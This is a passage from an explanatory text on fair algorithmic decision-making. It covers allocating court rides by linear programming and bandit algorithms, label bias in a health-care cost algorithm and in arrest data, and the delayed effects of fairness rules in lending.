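| Additional appearances | 30 | 29 | 26 |

Moving the first $400 to group B reduces court appearances by only one, because the office takes the money from lower-risk clients in group A. Moving the next $400 reduces them by another three, because the office then has to take rides from higher-risk clients.

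Equal spending still gives group A twice as many rides. If the office gave each group the same number of rides, each would get about 27, and the rides would produce about 24 additional appearances. Anyone who wants parity therefore has to decide what should be equal. The answer may also depend on the budget. If the office could afford a ride for everyone, it would spend twice as much on each client in group B, and group A would seem to have little reason to object.

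### Asking people about the trade-off

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 297 Americans about a similar choice, recruiting them online to resemble the adult population in sex, age and ethnicity. The survey described a fictional city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients, in which Black clients lived farther from court on average. All clients had a 75 percent chance of appearing without a ride, and the city had $50,000 to spend. Respondents chose among five policies on the frontier, including one that produced the most appearances and one that spent the same amount on each group.

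The vast majority of respondents were willing to give up some court appearances to spend more on Black clients, but beyond that they disagreed widely. Democrats and Republicans both chose close to equal spending on average, but people within each party chose very different policies. The same was true of men and women, and of people of different races.

Two smaller surveys had similar results. In the preprint of *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) asked 136 people about the share of rides, which the researchers thought was easier to understand than the share of spending. *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, describes a survey of 144 people. Only 19 percent chose the policy that would minimize jail overall, and the average respondent wanted 55 percent of rides to go to Black residents, who made up half the population.

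The researchers conclude that a fixed rule may not match what people want. The wide disagreement among respondents supports this conclusion, since no single rule could suit them all. But a supporter of parity could point out that the average respondent came close to choosing it.

The number of appearances respondents had to give up also matters. In the simulated city in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, giving half of the rides to Black residents instead of about 30 percent reduced the number of additional appearances from 730 to 710. Someone who accepts a loss of 20 appearances might reject a loss of 200. A survey would have to vary the size of the loss to distinguish people who weigh parity against appearances from those who want parity however many appearances are lost.

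Some people may also be unwilling to say how they would trade racial balance against other goals. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest showing them pairs of realistic scenarios and inferring their preferences from their choices. In the invented office, the first move of $400 narrows the gap in spending per client from $16 to $8 and results in one fewer appearance. The second closes the gap and results in three fewer. Someone who likes the intermediate policy best would accept the first exchange and reject the second, so for that person, narrowing the gap by a dollar is worth between 1/8 and 3/8 of an appearance. Asking about more pairs would narrow this range.

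### Turning preferences into a linear program

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues write such preferences as a utility function. With a penalty for unequal spending, it is

U(π) = E[r(X, π(X), Y)] − Σ λ_g |E[c | g] − E[c]|,

where the sum runs over all groups g. Here π is the policy, X is what the office knows about a client, π(X) is what the client gets, and Y is whether the client then appears. The function r gives the value of the decision and its outcome for one client, and E takes the average. The second part measures how far average spending on each group is from average spending on everyone, and multiplies the difference by a weight λ_g. A weight of zero means that the office does not care about the difference. The full version of the function can also penalize differences in other quantities, such as rides or appearances.

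The function r can reflect several judgments at once. An office might assign a value of 3 to an appearance and 1 to a ride, because clients may value a ride for its own sake. It might then double these values for clients who often encounter the police, since officers are more likely to arrest them on a warrant. A client who gets a ride and appears would count as 4, or as 8 if they often encounter the police.

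Such numbers should depend partly on what happens to people who miss court. Emanuel and Ho estimated the effects of a missed court date by randomly assigning nudges to appear and using the resulting differences in attendance.

The next step is to find the policy with the highest utility. A policy sets the probability of giving each type of client each kind of help. If preferences have the form above, finding the best policy is a linear program, which means maximizing a weighted sum of these probabilities subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Ordinary software solves such problems quickly.

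The absolute value in the penalty does not fit this form, so the standard method is to replace it with a new unknown, h. Let d be the difference in spending per client between two groups. Two constraints require h to be at least d and at least −d. Because a larger h lowers the score, the software makes h as small as these constraints allow, which is the absolute value of d.

Suppose the invented office would give up one appearance to narrow the spending gap by $4, so that each dollar of the gap counts as a loss of 0.25 appearances. Let p and q be the shares of higher-risk and lower-risk clients in group A who get rides, and let s be the share of group B who do. The office maximizes

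24p + 12q + 50s − 0.25h

within these limits:

1,200p + 800q + 4,000s ≤ 1,600,

−h ≤ 12p + 8q − 40s ≤ h,

with p, q and s between 0 and 1. The number 24 is the expected number of missed dates among the 60 higher-risk clients in group A, all of which rides would prevent. The first limit is the budget, and the second concerns the gap in spending per client.

We can solve this by hand, starting with the policy that produces the most appearances, where p = 1, q = 0.5 and s = 0. Moving $100 from lower-risk clients in group A to group B loses 0.25 appearances but narrows the gap by $2, which is worth 0.5 appearances. The office should therefore keep moving money until no lower-risk client in group A gets a ride. Moving another $100 would take it from higher-risk clients and lose 0.75 appearances, more than the 0.5 that narrowing the gap is worth, so the office should stop at p = 1, q = 0 and s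 = 0.1.

This is the intermediate policy. It scores 29 − 0.25 × 8 = 27, and the other two each score 26. Since the clients in group B are all alike, the office could pick the ten who get rides by lottery.

The office should maximize appearances if a dollar of the spending gap counts for less than 1/8 of an appearance, and spend equally if it counts for more than 3/8. Equal spending is therefore best only for people who give the gap enough weight.

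With only two options, a ride or nothing, the office can rank the clients in each group by ρ once it has decided how much to spend on each group. Ranking can fail when there are more options. In an example from the preprint by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, a cheap kind of help has the highest benefit per dollar. Giving it to everyone produces an average utility of 0.138. Spending the same money on a more expensive kind of help for the tenth of people who benefit most, and nothing on the rest, produces an average of 0.15. A linear program compares such combinations. With 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five options, the researchers' software solved the program in one to two seconds.

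Some preferences are too complicated for this method. The preprint proves that the problem is NP-hard if the utility function can take any form, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But the method works for many reasonable preferences. For instance, an office that cares only about the worse-off group can maximize the minimum that each group's average outcome must reach, which is also a linear program.

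### Learning what works while deciding

This requires knowing how much each client would benefit, and an office with a new program has no results to learn from. It could assign help at random in a trial, but then it would keep spending money on clients who gain little, even after the results had begun to show which clients those were.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues instead use bandit algorithms. For each new client, the algorithm estimates the benefits of each option from all earlier results, solves the linear program with these estimates, and chooses an option. It then adds the client's result to the data. It must sometimes try an option that does not look best, because a few unlucky results could otherwise make a useful option look worthless.

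The researchers tested three ways of doing this. Leaving costs aside for now, suppose a bus voucher seems to raise a client's chance of appearing by 12 points, with a plausible range of 10 to 14, and a ride seems to raise it by 10, with a range of 0 to 20. Epsilon-greedy usually chooses the voucher because it has the higher estimate, but in a small share of cases (10 percent in the preprint) it chooses at random. Thompson sampling draws one plausible value for each option and chooses the option with the higher draw, which would be the ride about a third of the time. The upper confidence bound method compares the tops of the two ranges and chooses the ride, because 20 is higher than 14. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the last two methods increasingly choose the option that really is better.

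A preference for equal spending need not require much more data. The researchers proved that an office relying on estimates loses at most twice the average error in its estimated benefits, where the error for each type of client is the largest among the options. Including spending in the objective adds nothing to this error because the office knows what rides cost. A penalty on unequal appearance rates would require the office to estimate those rates as well.

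The number of client types matters more. Even if the office sorted each trait into ten or fewer ranges, there could be up to 80,000 combinations, far too many to study separately. The researchers therefore assumed that traits such as age and distance affect court appearance similarly for all clients, so one client's results help predict another's.

The comparison of methods used 2,000 simulated trials. Each trial had 1,000 White and Vietnamese clients drawn from the Santa Clara records and a budget of $5,000. Each client could get a ride, a transit voucher or nothing. The main measure was regret, the utility lost compared with an office that knew every client's true chances from the start.

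Random assignment eventually found a nearly ideal policy, but with a lot of regret. Stopping the randomization early reduced the regret but left the office with a worse policy. Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound method had much less regret than random assignment and found better policies after any given number of clients. Epsilon-greedy also reduced regret, but it learned more slowly. Random trials that gave paid help to fewer clients found policies of similar quality for less money, but clients did worse during the trial.

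The simulations also tested whether the penalty reduced unequal spending. Under the upper confidence bound method, spending per Vietnamese client was $3.36 below the overall average of $5 without the penalty and $2.21 below it with the penalty. Under Thompson sampling, the difference fell from $2.19 to $1.21.

It is unclear which weight produced these figures. The journal article gives the weight, λ, as 0.0006 when it describes the simulation, but as 0.004 when it reports the spending differences. The preprint reports the same differences, with a weight of 0.004 in the main text and 0.0004 in an appendix. A weight of 0.004 means giving up four appearances per 1,000 clients to reduce the total of the groups' spending differences by $1, while 0.0006 means giving up less than one. In the invented office, the larger weight would lead to equal spending and the smaller one to the most appearances.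 The simulations therefore show that a penalty can narrow the gap, but not how strong the preference for equal spending must be to do so.

The simulated clients were also easier to help than real ones. About 90 percent of real clients in Santa Clara appeared in court, but Chohlas-Wood and colleagues lowered the rate in the preprint's simulation to about 51 percent, partly to bring it closer to rates elsewhere. They also made Vietnamese clients more likely to appear than White clients by a wider margin than in the real data, which increased the conflict between appearances and equal spending. In the preprint's equations, a ride raised a client's chance of appearing from 50 to 98 percent, and a voucher raised it to 74 percent for someone living five miles away. An office would need many more clients to detect smaller effects.

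Real results also take time to arrive. The office may offer a ride weeks before the hearing, so it must make other decisions before it learns whether the client appeared. Thompson sampling seems to work better with such delays than the upper confidence bound method. The office could also spend less while it waits, or use an early sign of success, such as a client's promise to attend.

Such a promise predicts attendance well, but it may not show whether the help worked. In the 2025 study of text reminders, 2.9 percent of clients who confirmed they would attend received a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8 percent of those who did not confirm. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues caution that reliable clients may be more likely to reply. If offering rides led more clients to reply but no more to appear, an algorithm that learned from the replies would overestimate the benefit of rides.

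### Whether rides and reminders work

The only randomized evidence from a court gives little support for a large effect of transport on appearance, let alone for the convenient assumption that everyone with a ride appears. *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?* (Brough, Freedman and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 468 defendants in Seattle who were leaving jail after their first hearing. On randomly chosen days, eligible defendants received a public transit card. The first cards held $15. Half of the defendants who got one spent the money within 22 days, but the next hearing was 27 days away on average, so the researchers switched to passes that gave two to three months of free travel.

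People with the passes used them heavily, boarding buses and trains almost once a day on average, but they did not miss court less often. Overall, 47 percent of defendants with a pass and 42 percent of those without one missed their first pretrial hearing. Among those in the study while the researchers were handing out the longer passes, the rate was 49 percent in both groups. Only one of twelve comparisons was statistically significant at the 5 percent level: 51 percent of people with a pass had a warrant issued for missing a hearing, compared with 40 percent of those without. That difference may be due to chance, given the number of comparisons.

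The pandemic ended the trial early, with about an eighth of the planned 4,000 participants, so it cannot rule out a useful effect. The cards could have reduced missed first hearings by up to 6 percentage points overall, and the longer pass by up to 15. Preventing one missed date would cost at least $900 with the cards overall, or at least $500 with the longer pass. Brough and colleagues compare this with an estimate that a missed date costs a court $454 in staff time. Dane County's *failure to appear in court* quotes a 2025 estimate of $1,496 in public costs, which includes possible jail time. By that estimate, the cards would be worth their cost if their effect were as large as the trial allows, but not if they did not reduce missed hearings, which was the trial's main result.

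The Seattle trial tested transit cards rather than car rides from home on the day of the hearing. The court was also easy to reach by bus and light rail, and the trial did not select the people who would benefit most, whereas the method in *Learning to Be Fair* is meant to do so. J-PAL's *Lowered Failure to Appear in Criminal Cases Through Free Rideshare Transportation* describes a plan to offer rides to court to about 400 defendants in Massachusetts and compare them with 400 others. This second trial was due to start in 2021, but its results do not seem to be public. Research on rides to medical appointments is mixed, and at least one study found that offering rides without selecting patients did not raise average attendance.

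The best policy also depends on how well rides work. Suppose rides in the invented office bring in only half of the clients who would otherwise miss court. The three policies then produce 15, 14.5 and 13 additional appearances. If each dollar of the gap still counts as a loss of 0.25 appearances, their scores are 11, 12.5 and 13. Equal spending is now best because it gives up fewer appearances when rides are less effective. If rides had no effect, equal spending would not reduce appearances, but the office should then spend its money on something else.

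Text reminders are one alternative, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested by randomly assigning 5,709 clients of the Santa Clara public defender to receive them or not. The messages went out seven days, three days and one day before each court date. At the first court date, 12.1 percent of clients without reminders received a bench warrant, compared with 9.7 percent of those with reminders. Judges jailed 6.6 percent of clients without reminders because of a missed date, compared with 5.2 percent of those with reminders.

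The messages cost about 60 cents per client per case. Since 1.4 percent of clients avoided jail because of them, the office spent roughly $43 on messages for each person it kept out of jail. A ride for a client who lives three miles from court costs $30. If such clients already have a 90 percent chance of appearing, the office pays $300 per additional appearance, even if every client given a ride appears.

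Other studies suggest that reminders help, though not everywhere. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that clearer summons forms and text messages reduced missed dates in New York City by 13 to 21 percent. In *Court date reminders reduce court nonappearance*, Zottola, Crozier and colleagues (2023) combined 12 studies of 79,255 people and reached the conclusion in their title. But of five earlier randomized trials of text messages that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list, only two found statistically significant reductions. Two others found smaller reductions and one found a slight increase in warrants, but all three results could be due to chance.

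Reminders create less conflict between increasing court appearances and spending equally, because a text message costs the same wherever the client lives. They may also narrow racial gaps. In *The benefits of live court date reminder phone calls during pretrial case processing*, reminder calls reduced missed court dates by 37 percent, and people of color benefited more than white people. But reminders do not reach clients whose phone numbers are missing or wrong. In the Santa Clara trial, 57 of the 2,898 people in the reminder group replied that the office had the wrong number.

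An office could offer both reminders and rides, and the linear program can include any combination as an option. The office would then need new estimates of who misses court, because a model trained on data from before the reminders would overestimate the risk for clients who now get them, and so exaggerate the benefit of giving them rides.

### Whose preferences and which options

The surveys asked the general public, but clients, crime victims, public defenders and taxpayers may have different preferences. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that identifying the relevant people is a difficult problem with no general solution, and they treat survey answers as only one input to a decision.

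Combining people's answers is a further problem. If people differ only in the weight they give to the spending gap, the policy preferred by the person with the middle weight would beat any other policy on the frontier in a majority vote. But if group B were a minority whose members cared much more about the gap than others did, a majority vote might leave them with few rides.

People's preferences also depend on their factual beliefs. In Fishbane and colleagues' laboratory experiments, members of the public saw missing court as more deliberate than criminal justice professionals did, and this belief made them less willing to support clearer forms and reminders. A survey that does not explain why people miss court may therefore record a mistaken belief as if it were a value.

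*First-See-Then-Design* defines separate utilities for the decision-maker, the people affected by the decisions, and a social planner who judges how benefits fall across groups. Everyone looks at the possible trade-offs before choosing a policy. In its lending example, a bank that could use different thresholds for different groups kept about 98 percent of its maximum utility when the planner's goal was to help the worse-off group. Completely closing the gap between the groups left the bank with less than 75 percent. People who committed to closing the gap before seeing these figures might regret it.

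As in college admissions, the law may rule out some preferences, because in many situations a US agency may not use race to decide who gets help. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest using geography or income instead. In the invented office, distance separates the two groups perfectly, so spending equally on near and distant neighborhoods would also mean spending equally on groups A and B. In a real county, where groups share some neighborhoods, some racial gap could remain.

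A linear program also chooses only among the options it is given. The harm in this example comes mostly from jail, and people are jailed because judges issue warrants. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that discouraging judges from issuing warrants for missed dates might be simpler than providing rides and reduce jail time more. Fewer people might then come to court, but reminders, social services or rides could offset some of that. Judges could also save warrants for people who clearly refuse to cooperate, and courts could handle minor cases online. If a missed date no longer led to jail, a ride to court would help a client less, and the office might have better uses for its $50,000.

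## Extra care for the sick: a model that predicted cost instead of need

A public defender can check court records to see whether each client appeared, which is the outcome that rides are supposed to improve. A hospital has no such record of how much help a patient needs, so anyone who wants to predict need has to choose a proxy from the data. A poor proxy can spoil every later calculation of error rates or utility.

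Many US health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose which patients to enroll. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms.

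### Equal scores, unequal health

The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The health system treated the prediction as a measure of need. It automatically marked the top 3 percent of patients for its program and asked the doctors of everyone else above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

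Researchers outside a company can rarely find out what its algorithm predicts. But Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, inputs, later costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, so they could compare how sick Black and White patients with the same score turned out to be.

At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

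Yet the algorithm's scores were close to calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insured patients can still lack transport to a clinic or time off work, and some distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. Black patients also had lower costs for outpatient specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

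### Two equally sick patients

A model's label is the recorded outcome it learns to predict. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between the label and what people want to know, where the mismatch differs between groups.

Imagine eight patients, four in each of two groups. Each chronic illness leads to $4,000 of treatment a year in group A but only $3,000 in group B, whose members have more trouble seeing a doctor.

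| Chronic illnesses | Cost of the patient in group A | Cost of the patient in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $24,000 | $18,000 |
| 5 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| 4 | $16,000 | $12,000 |
| 3 | $12,000 | $9,000 |

The two patients with five illnesses are equally sick, but a model that predicts costs perfectly gives them different scores. It gives the same score, $12,000, to a patient in group A with three illnesses and a patient in group B with four.

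Suppose a program has four places and takes the patients with the highest predicted costs. It admits three people from group A and one from group B. An auditor who treats costs above $15,000 as the outcome finds a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so the program satisfies equalized odds. But if the auditor instead defines need as having at least five illnesses, the program admits both patients in need from group A but only one of the two from group B.

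Switching from parity to utility does not help if the label stays the same. An analyst who values the program by the predicted costs of the people in it gives this policy a score of $78,000. Replacing the group A patient who has four illnesses with the group B patient who has five lowers the score to $77,000, even though the program then covers 22 illnesses instead of 21. Judging a policy by its consequences protects against label bias only if someone first checks that the label measures the consequence people care about.

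### What a different label changes

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated closing the gap in health. They replaced White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The simulation behind this result used the patients' actual health, which nobody can know in advance, rather than a model trained on a new label. It also swapped patients in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff never took anyone's place. The result therefore doesn't show the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, although Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe it that way in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*.

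Obermeyer and colleagues tested new labels in a separate experiment. They trained three models in the same way, without using race: one to predict total costs, one to predict avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and one to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
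|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Using chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubles the share of Black patients. It also finds people with about 40 percent more of the illness, so in this case a fairer selection does not compromise the program's medical purpose.

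The developer's choice to predict cost was understandable, since these programs are partly meant to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system that only wants to save money therefore has reason to predict avoidable costs, which would also bring more Black patients into the program. Whether to predict avoidable costs or illness is a harder choice, and depends on what the program is for.

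Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made it 18.3 percent, and choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because the simulation ignored some eligibility rules they had to follow.

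The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the developer tried a new label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The study did not name the product, but GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, New York regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the study had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but the model was used to choose patients for extra care, which should depend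 on need, not cost.

### Diagnoses instead of blood tests

A label can also be biased when it is meant to measure health rather than cost. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used data from the NHANES health survey to train a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes. They then compared its scores with a label that also counted cases found by the survey's blood test. The model understated the risk in every group, but most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably because they have less access to doctors.

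Including race in this model had fixed the errors of the race-blind model, but it could not fix these errors, because a model that predicts diagnoses accurately for each group also reproduces each group's missed diagnoses.

Suppose two patients each have a 2 percent risk of diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed 80 percent of cases in the first patient's group and 60 percent in the second's. A model that predicts diagnoses perfectly gives them scores of 1.6 and 1.2 percent, so with a threshold of 1.5 percent, only the first patient gets a test. If finding a case is worth 67 tests, testing the second patient appears to lose the equivalent of 0.2 tests (0.012 × 67 − 1). At the patient's true risk of 2 percent, testing gains the equivalent of 0.34 tests (0.02 × 67 − 1).

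The same problem may affect the hospital study, since patients' records list only the chronic conditions that doctors have diagnosed. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the real gap in health was larger than the study reported, and a model trained on recorded conditions would still understate Black patients' needs. The laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgment, but they too exist only for people who get tested.

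### Choosing and testing a label

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) advises organizations to write down what an ideal algorithm would predict before they look at any data, and then to find out what their algorithm actually predicts. The second step can take persistence. In the playbook's example, the head of a health team says the algorithm predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional materials show that this means next year's costs.

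The next step is to check whether people with the same score have the same needs in every group, using the best available measure of need. If they do not, the organization can retrain the model on a label closer to need, collect better data or stop using the algorithm. The usual accuracy checks cannot replace this comparison, because they measure how well the model predicts its current label. Ragnedda and Ruiu make a similar point about the audits that regulators increasingly require. They want auditors to report who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered.

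Some of this work can be automated. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a metric for comparing possible labels in advance. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed significantly between Black and White patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. But someone still has to think of a better label and have data on it.

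### When arrests stand in for crime

Courts want to know who will commit an offense, but nobody has a complete record of offenses, and the data show whom the police arrest instead. ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on new charges, so their figures counted defendants who reoffended without getting caught as not having reoffended.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) repeats the common worry that police concentrate on poorer neighborhoods and so bias crime data against Black Americans. There is good evidence of this for drug offenses, so many researchers have preferred to predict arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion.

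In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) compared arrest rates by the offender's race, using police reports of violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of incidents with a White offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault, at 62 and 44 percent, and robbery, at 36 and 19 percent, and it was small for murder and rape. So for the most common violent crimes, arrest data may understate offending by Black people relative to White people.

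Much of the gap comes from where people live. Police made an arrest in 26 percent of reported simple assaults in Memphis, where 89 percent of the offenders were Black, and in 54 percent in Nashville, where 57 percent were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. If two defendants, one from each city, both have a 40 percent chance of committing an assault that someone reports, their chances of arrest are about 10 percent in Memphis and 22 percent in Nashville. A tool that predicts arrests accurately would rate the Nashville defendant as about twice as dangerous.

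Fogliato and colleagues doubt that anyone could correct for this with police reports alone. The reports do not identify offenders, so researchers cannot follow a person over time, and they seldom show why the police made no arrest. They also omit unreported crimes, which in 2019 included about three in five violent victimizations. Since the direction of the bias varies by crime and place, a correction based on a guess could make it worse.

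One partial remedy is to give the model less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can improve predictions of the true outcome. Suppose two defendants each have three past arrests. Police make an arrest for half of all offenses in the first defendant's neighborhood and a quarter in the second's, so the two have probably committed about 6 and 12 offenses. If the number of future offenses falls halfway between a person's past number and a general average of 4, the first will commit 5 more and the second 8. But the first can expect 2.5 arrests and the second 2, so a model trained to predict arrests would wrongly rank the first as riskier if it knew their neighborhoods.

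A model that includes neighborhood will rate the first defendant as the greater risk, which is correct for arrests but not for crime. Without neighborhood, the model gives both defendants the same score, which is closer to their actual risk of committing a crime. In general, it is better to leave out a variable if, among otherwise similar people, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or with fewer arrests but more crime. This qualifies the lesson from diabetes screening, where withholding race made every group worse off. The label there included blood tests, so more information improved predictions of the disease itself.

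Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same effect in a synthetic version of the hospital data. They trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 variables, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic traits such as race. At every program size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

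For crime, however, nobody can observe whether a variable meets the condition. In simulations based on 25,918 felony cases, leaving out neighborhood helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than similar people arrested elsewhere. It hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome for a small sample where possible, and otherwise testing a range of plausible assumptions.

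A court could do this with a single score. If a tool gives a defendant a 10 percent chance of being arrested for assault, the chance of a reported assault is about 19 percent at Nashville's arrest rate and 38 percent at Memphis's. A judge who detains only people with a risk above 50 percent can release this defendant without knowing which rate applies. If the threshold is 30 percent, the decision depends on the arrest rate, which the judge can't learn from the score, so the score alone is a poor reason to jail someone.

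## Lending: effects that appear after the loan

Banks can measure the outcome they care about better than courts can, because they see which borrowers repay. But a loan also affects the borrower's later access to credit. Repaying builds a credit history that makes the next loan easier to get, while defaulting can make it hard to borrow for years. A rule that gives a group more loans can therefore leave its members with worse credit than before if enough of them default.

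In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when this happens, using a simple model that much of the later research on long-term fairness builds on.

### The outcome curve

The model follows one round of lending. An applicant with credit score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repaying raises the score and defaulting lowers it, by 75 and 150 points in the paper's simulation. The expected change from a loan is then

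Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x)) = 225ρ(x) − 150,

which is positive only if the applicant's chance of repaying is above two thirds. People who are refused a loan keep the same score on average. The average change in a group's score is

Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan.

Suppose the bank lends to the applicants with the highest scores first and works its way down. The outcome curve plots the average change in the group's score against the share of the group that gets a loan. It starts at zero, rises as long as the next borrower is more than two-thirds likely to repay, then falls, and may drop below zero if the bank keeps lending. Liu and colleagues call a positive average change improvement, no change stagnation, and a negative change decline or "active harm". They call it relative harm when a group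 does worse than it would if the bank simply maximized profit, even if the group's average score rises.

An invented group A of 100 applicants illustrates the curve.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants | Expected change from a loan | Group average if the bank lends to everyone down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 70% | 20 | +7.5 | +12 |
| 50% | 30 | −37.5 | +0.75 |
| 30% | 30 | −82.5 | −24 |

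The curve peaks when 40 percent of the group gets a loan and crosses zero at about 71 percent. Even at the peak, 8 of every 40 borrowers can expect to lose 150 points, while the other 32 can expect to gain 75.

If the bank earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, it expects to profit only from applicants who are more than 80 percent likely to repay, so it lends to 20 people in group A. Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximizing bank never lowers a group's average score if the chance of repayment it needs to break even is higher than the chance at which a loan leaves the borrower's expected score unchanged. They consider this condition realistic because a bank can lose the whole amount it lent but earns only interest. The condition may not hold for every lender. A lender that earned as much from a repaid loan as it lost from a default would lend to anyone with a better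 than even chance of repaying, even though a loan lowers the expected score of anyone whose chance is below two thirds.

### When parity rules help and when they harm

Suppose the bank also serves a group B, where 80 percent of applicants have a 90 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 50 percent chance. Without a constraint, it lends to 80 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A. Demographic parity requires it to lend to the same share of applicants in each group.

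The share the bank chooses depends on the sizes of the groups. If group B has 900 applicants, raising the share by one percentage point means one more loan in group A and nine more in group B. The bank earns 4.5 units from nine loans to good borrowers in group B, while it loses only 2.5 on a loan to even the riskiest applicant in group A. It therefore lends to 80 percent of each group, and group A's average score falls by 7.5 points.

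If group B has only 200 applicants, each percentage point adds two loans there, which together earn 1 unit. That covers the loss of 0.5 on a group A applicant with a 70 percent chance of repaying, but not the loss of 1.5 on one with a 50 percent chance. So the bank stops at 40 percent, which happens to be the peak of group A's curve.

Equal opportunity instead compares the share of each group's future repayers who get a loan. Without a constraint, that share is 32 percent in group A and 88 percent in group B. The table shows what happens to group A under each rule.

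| Rule | Applicants in group B | Share of group A that gets a loan | Average change in group A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 200 or 900 | 20% | +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 900 | 70% | +0.75 |
| Demographic parity | 900 | 80% | −7.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 200 | 40% | +12 |
| Demographic parity | 200 | 40% | +12 |

Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Demographic parity is most dangerous for a small group whose members repay less often, because the bank gives up little profit by lending to them too freely. Equal opportunity is safer if the two groups' score distributions differ only in their average, but in some cases it harms the group while demographic parity helps it.

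Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30 percent of people in group A have a 90 percent chance of repaying a loan and the rest have a 5 percent chance. In group B, which is the same size, 60 percent have a 90 percent chance and the rest have a 70 percent chance. A profit-maximizing bank that lends only to people with a 90 percent chance lends to twice as many people in group B, but it reaches 89 percent of future repayers in group A and only 66 percent in group B. Equal opportunity requires these shares to be equal, and the bank's cheapest way to comply is to cut lending in group A from 30 percent of the group to about 22 percent.

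Liu and colleagues' paper is mainly about the harm of lending to people who cannot repay. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) instead summarizes the harm in that paper as the opposite problem, denying people opportunities to build a credit history, which fits the last example.

A parity rule that helps group A can also hurt group B. When group B has 200 applicants, demographic parity raises group A's average by 1.5 points, but it cuts group B's share of loans from 80 to 40 percent and its average gain from 42 points to 21. The bank's profit falls from 90 units to 40.

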